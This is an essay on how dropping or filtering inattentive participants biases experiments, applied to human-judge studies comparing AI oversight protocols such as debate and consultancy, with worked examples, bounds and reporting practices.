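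Adjusting for effort in a regression has the same flaw as dropping people. Montgomery and colleagues show this with their own experiment, in which 1,234 people read about Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. Half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Reading this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers adjusted for how far people placed themselves from Eid politically, the effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer significant. Among people who placed themselves close to her, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

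The endorsement had changed which people felt close to Eid. People who read about it thought she was more conservative, so those who still placed themselves near her were more conservative than those who did so in the other group. An experimenter who compares oversight protocols only among judges who spent at least three minutes, or who holds rated effort constant, risks the same kind of reversal, because a protocol can change how long judges spend and how hard they feel they worked.

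Dropping individual decisions is no safer. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and engaged judges are right on 90% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. Under one protocol, judges rush 10% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones. If the experimenter removes the rushed decisions, three-quarters of those left are on easy cases, and accuracy is 82.5%. A second protocol that keeps judges engaged on every case looks worse, at 75%, only because none of its hard cases were removed.

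### Equal failure rates don't remove the problem

Similar numbers of failures in each group aren't enough to justify an exclusion, though researchers sometimes use them as a defense. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove this in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, where a manipulation check is a question that tests whether people took in the treatment. In the example above, suppose that 25 diligent judges also fail in the less tiring group, perhaps because its check is a trick question that annoys careful readers. Both groups have lost 25% of their judges, but one scores 73.3% and the other 66.7%.

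Something similar happened when Aronow and colleagues repeated a well-known survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Participants read an article saying that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory had a 90% chance of success, while a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the group. They then answered a question about how the article had compared the two weapons. Similar shares failed in the 90% group (6.4%) and the 45% group (7.5%). But after weighting the sample to resemble the original survey's, women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% group and 63.7% in the 45% group.

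The original researchers had dropped everyone who failed, and reported that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional option got worse. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was practically the same whether the conventional option was 70% or 45% effective. Some people had read a moderate difference in effectiveness as a large one, failed the check for that reason, and supported the strike. Their misreading was part of how the article affected opinion, and dropping them hid it. Judges can likewise fail a question about a debate because the debate misled them, and an experimenter would want to know that about the protocol.

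Testing for differences between the groups can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. As Montgomery and colleagues point out, failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none, and the people who remain may differ in ways nobody measured.

### An experiment that excluded a quarter of its participants

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (December 2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked people to decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie-detection system. They randomly assigned participants to a system that was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and participants followed the more accurate one more closely.

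They had recruited 493 people and analysed 373:

| Reason for exclusion | When the researchers measured it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to set two sliders to specified values | During the task | 66 |
| Couldn't recall the AI system's accuracy | After the task | 52 |
| Gave more than three identical answers in a row | Across the task | 2 |
| Finished more than two standard deviations faster than average | Across the task | 0 |

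The recall question is the most worrying because it tests memory of the AI system's accuracy, which the researchers had varied. People who paid no attention to the accuracy had little reason to remember it, and it probably had little influence on their answers. Removing them could make accuracy seem to matter more than it did across the whole sample. People may also find one of the two accuracy figures easier to remember than the other. The slider check is less directly related to the treatment, but a system that is wrong almost half the time might still lead more people to stop concentrating.

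These are reasons for caution, but they don't prove that the main result is wrong. Counting the failures in each group and repeating the analysis with everyone who finished would help show whether it is. The exclusions also reduced precision, since the researchers had calculated that they needed 454 people.

The slider check shows how easily a measure can flag participants who were paying attention. After some participants reported that the slider had moved slightly when they submitted it, the researchers accepted answers within two points of the target.

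### A speed limit that nobody can break

The rule about finishing times flagged nobody, which is weak evidence that nobody rushed. Completion times usually have a long tail because a few people take a break or leave the page open. Those long times can raise the standard deviation so much that the cut-off, two standard deviations below the mean, falls below zero. If a task takes 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 11, the rule excludes only people who finish in less than 20 − 2 × 11 = −2 minutes.

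A rule that flags judges whose times are more than two standard deviations below the mean can't flag anyone if the standard deviation is more than half the mean, because the cut-off is then below zero. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the times themselves is about 53% of the mean, so even a judge who finishes in one second passes. If the log-scale standard deviation is 0.4, the cut-off is above zero but so low that the rule would flag only about one ordinary judge in 100,000.

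Applying the rule to log times gives a usable cut-off. For a median of 20 minutes and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 20 × *e*^(−1), or about 7.4 minutes (*e* here is the constant 2.718). But this cut-off flags about 2% of judges even if all of them are careful. A minimum based on reading speed doesn't have this problem.

### Filtering changes whose judgement counts

Exclusion can also change a result when a study has no groups to compare. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale, so filtering made the panel stricter. If the inconsistent raters had only added random noise, filtering them out would have made the verdicts more precise without shifting them in either direction.

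Some of this link could come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the filter favoured people with a particular outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics explained little of it. They leave open whether filtering would improve an AI system trained on the ratings.

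Filtering judges by consistency in an oversight experiment may likewise change the panel's criterion. If the more permissive judges are also less consistent, the filtered panel will catch more of an AI system's errors and reject more of its sound answers, even if it is no better at telling them apart. Comparing hit and false-alarm rates before and after filtering would reveal this.

### Checking judges before assigning them

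The simplest remedy is to run the checks before random assignment. Everyone judges the same short practice debate, and the experimenter assigns only those who pass. In the example of the diligent and hurried judges, removing half the hurried people at this stage would leave both groups scoring 73.3%, so the comparison would be fair. But the result would apply only to the sort of people who pass, and the practice debate can't detect someone who loses interest an hour later.

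Early checks can also make judges more careful in later cases. Matthew Blackwell and colleagues describe the same dilemma in political surveys, where asking a question before the treatment can change how people respond to the treatment, and asking it afterwards can introduce post-treatment bias. They cite research finding that some effects of earlier questions lasted for weeks. Holding the practice debate in a separate session a few days earlier should help, but may not remove the influence entirely.

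If the practice debate has several questions, the experimenter can keep everyone, record each judge's score, and compare the protocols separately among more and less attentive judges. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 70% to 82% among the attentive half and from 60% to 61% among the rest. This would suggest that debate helps people who read it, and that the overall gain of 6.5 points understates how much it helps them. But attentive judges may also be more able, so attention may not explain the difference between the halves. The experiment also has to be large enough to show that the two gains really differ.

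### Reporting everyone first

The analysis should start with an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to one protocol with everyone assigned to the other. In the example, this correctly gives 70% for both groups. The experimenter should also report how many people failed each check under each protocol, because a difference in failure rates is a finding about the protocols.

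Preregistration, which means publishing the exclusion rules before collecting data, prevents researchers from trying several cut-offs and keeping the one that gives the best result. A useful rule states the exact threshold, when the experimenter takes the measurement, and what happens to the data of people who fail. But a preregistered rule, such as the two-minute minimum that Recchia and colleagues used, can still bias a comparison.

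Some judges quit before the end, and a tiring protocol may make hurried judges quit more often. Montgomery and colleagues recommend calculating the most extreme results that the missing people could have produced. If 10 of 100 judges leave before answering anything and the other 90 are right 70% of the time, the accuracy of all 100 would have been between 63%, if the missing judges had got everything wrong, and 73%, if they had got everything right. This range is wide, which is a good reason to pay judges in a way that keeps them until the end.

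The same caution applies to people suspected of using a chatbot. Experimenters have good reason to remove accounts run by programs, preferably using evidence that doesn't depend on the protocol, such as an identity check. But a real person may have used a chatbot because the debate was too long. Comparing results with and without these people will show how much excluding them changes the findings.

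### Bounds for judges who would always pass

An experimenter may want to know how a protocol affects attentive judges but have only attention checks that judges took after being assigned to a protocol. Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate a range for the effect on judges who would pass the checks under either protocol. The experimenter can't identify these judges individually, because each judge saw only one protocol, but the failure rates limit how many there can be.

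In the example, 25% of judges fail under the tiring protocol and none fail under the less tiring one. Everyone who passed under the tiring protocol would therefore have passed under the other one too, and these judges score 73.3%. The less tiring group still includes the 25% who would have failed under the tiring protocol, but the experimenter doesn't know which judges they are.

- If they are the least accurate judges, removing them leaves 50 diligent and 25 hurried judges, who score 73.3%.
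- If they are the most accurate judges, removing them leaves 25 diligent and 50 hurried judges, who score 66.7%.

The tiring protocol's effect on judges who would always pass is therefore between 0 and 6.7 points. This range includes the true effect, which is zero, whereas dropping the judges who failed gave a false gain of 3.3 points.

When people fail under both protocols, the experimenter has to trim both groups. The share of passing judges to remove from each group is the other group's failure rate divided by the group's own pass rate. If 25% fail in each group, the share is 0.25/0.75, or a third. If half fail in each, the share is 100%, and the method gives no information. Bounds also widen when judges' scores vary a lot, as they will if each judge decides only four cases. In the nuclear weapons experiment, the ranges for the different groups overlapped even though few people failed,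 so Aronow and colleagues could conclude very little about people who would always have passed.

Dividing the overall gap between protocols by the engagement rate gives the effect on engaged decisions only if the same decisions would be engaged under either protocol and the protocol has no effect on the others. If the gap is 12 points and 60% of decisions are engaged, the estimated effect is 12/0.6, or 20 points. Researchers use a similar calculation in medical trials where some patients don't take their assigned drug. But when judges defer to an AI adviser, the protocol does affect unengaged decisions, because the judges' accuracy depends on which answer the protocol shows them.

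### When engagement is part of the effect

Poor engagement may be an effect of the protocol, though all these corrections treat it as a fault in the experiment. An organization choosing a protocol for its ordinary reviewers therefore needs the unadjusted comparison, with every judge included. For example, if judges lose interest because a consultancy is dull, excluding them would hide the consultancy's main weakness.

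Other experimenters want to know whether debate brings out facts that a single adviser would hide. They can't isolate this effect by adjusting for measured effort, but they can change effort directly by randomly assigning each judge both to a protocol and to either ordinary or strong motivation. Strong motivation could mean supervised work with a large bonus.

Suppose debate beats consultancy by 12 points with ordinary judges, and strong motivation raises engagement to 95% under both protocols. If judges guess whenever they aren't engaged, the accuracy model gives very different predictions for the two explanations.

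| Why debate does better | Ordinary judges | Strongly motivated judges |
|---|---|---|
| It holds attention (90% of decisions engaged against 50%), and engaged judges are right 80% of the time with either protocol | 77% against 65% | 78.5% against 78.5% |
| It gives better information (engaged judges are right 80% of the time against 60%), and 60% of decisions are engaged with either protocol | 68% against 56% | 78.5% against 59.5% |

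If debate only keeps judges' attention, its advantage disappears once every judge is trying. If it instead gives them better information, the advantage grows from 12 points to 19, because the results include fewer guesses. A real protocol may do both, in which case the advantage could stay about the same.

The design depends on strong motivation raising engagement under both protocols, and the measures tested in the pilot are the best way to check that it did. Here the experimenter uses them only to describe engagement in each group and keeps every judge in the comparison.
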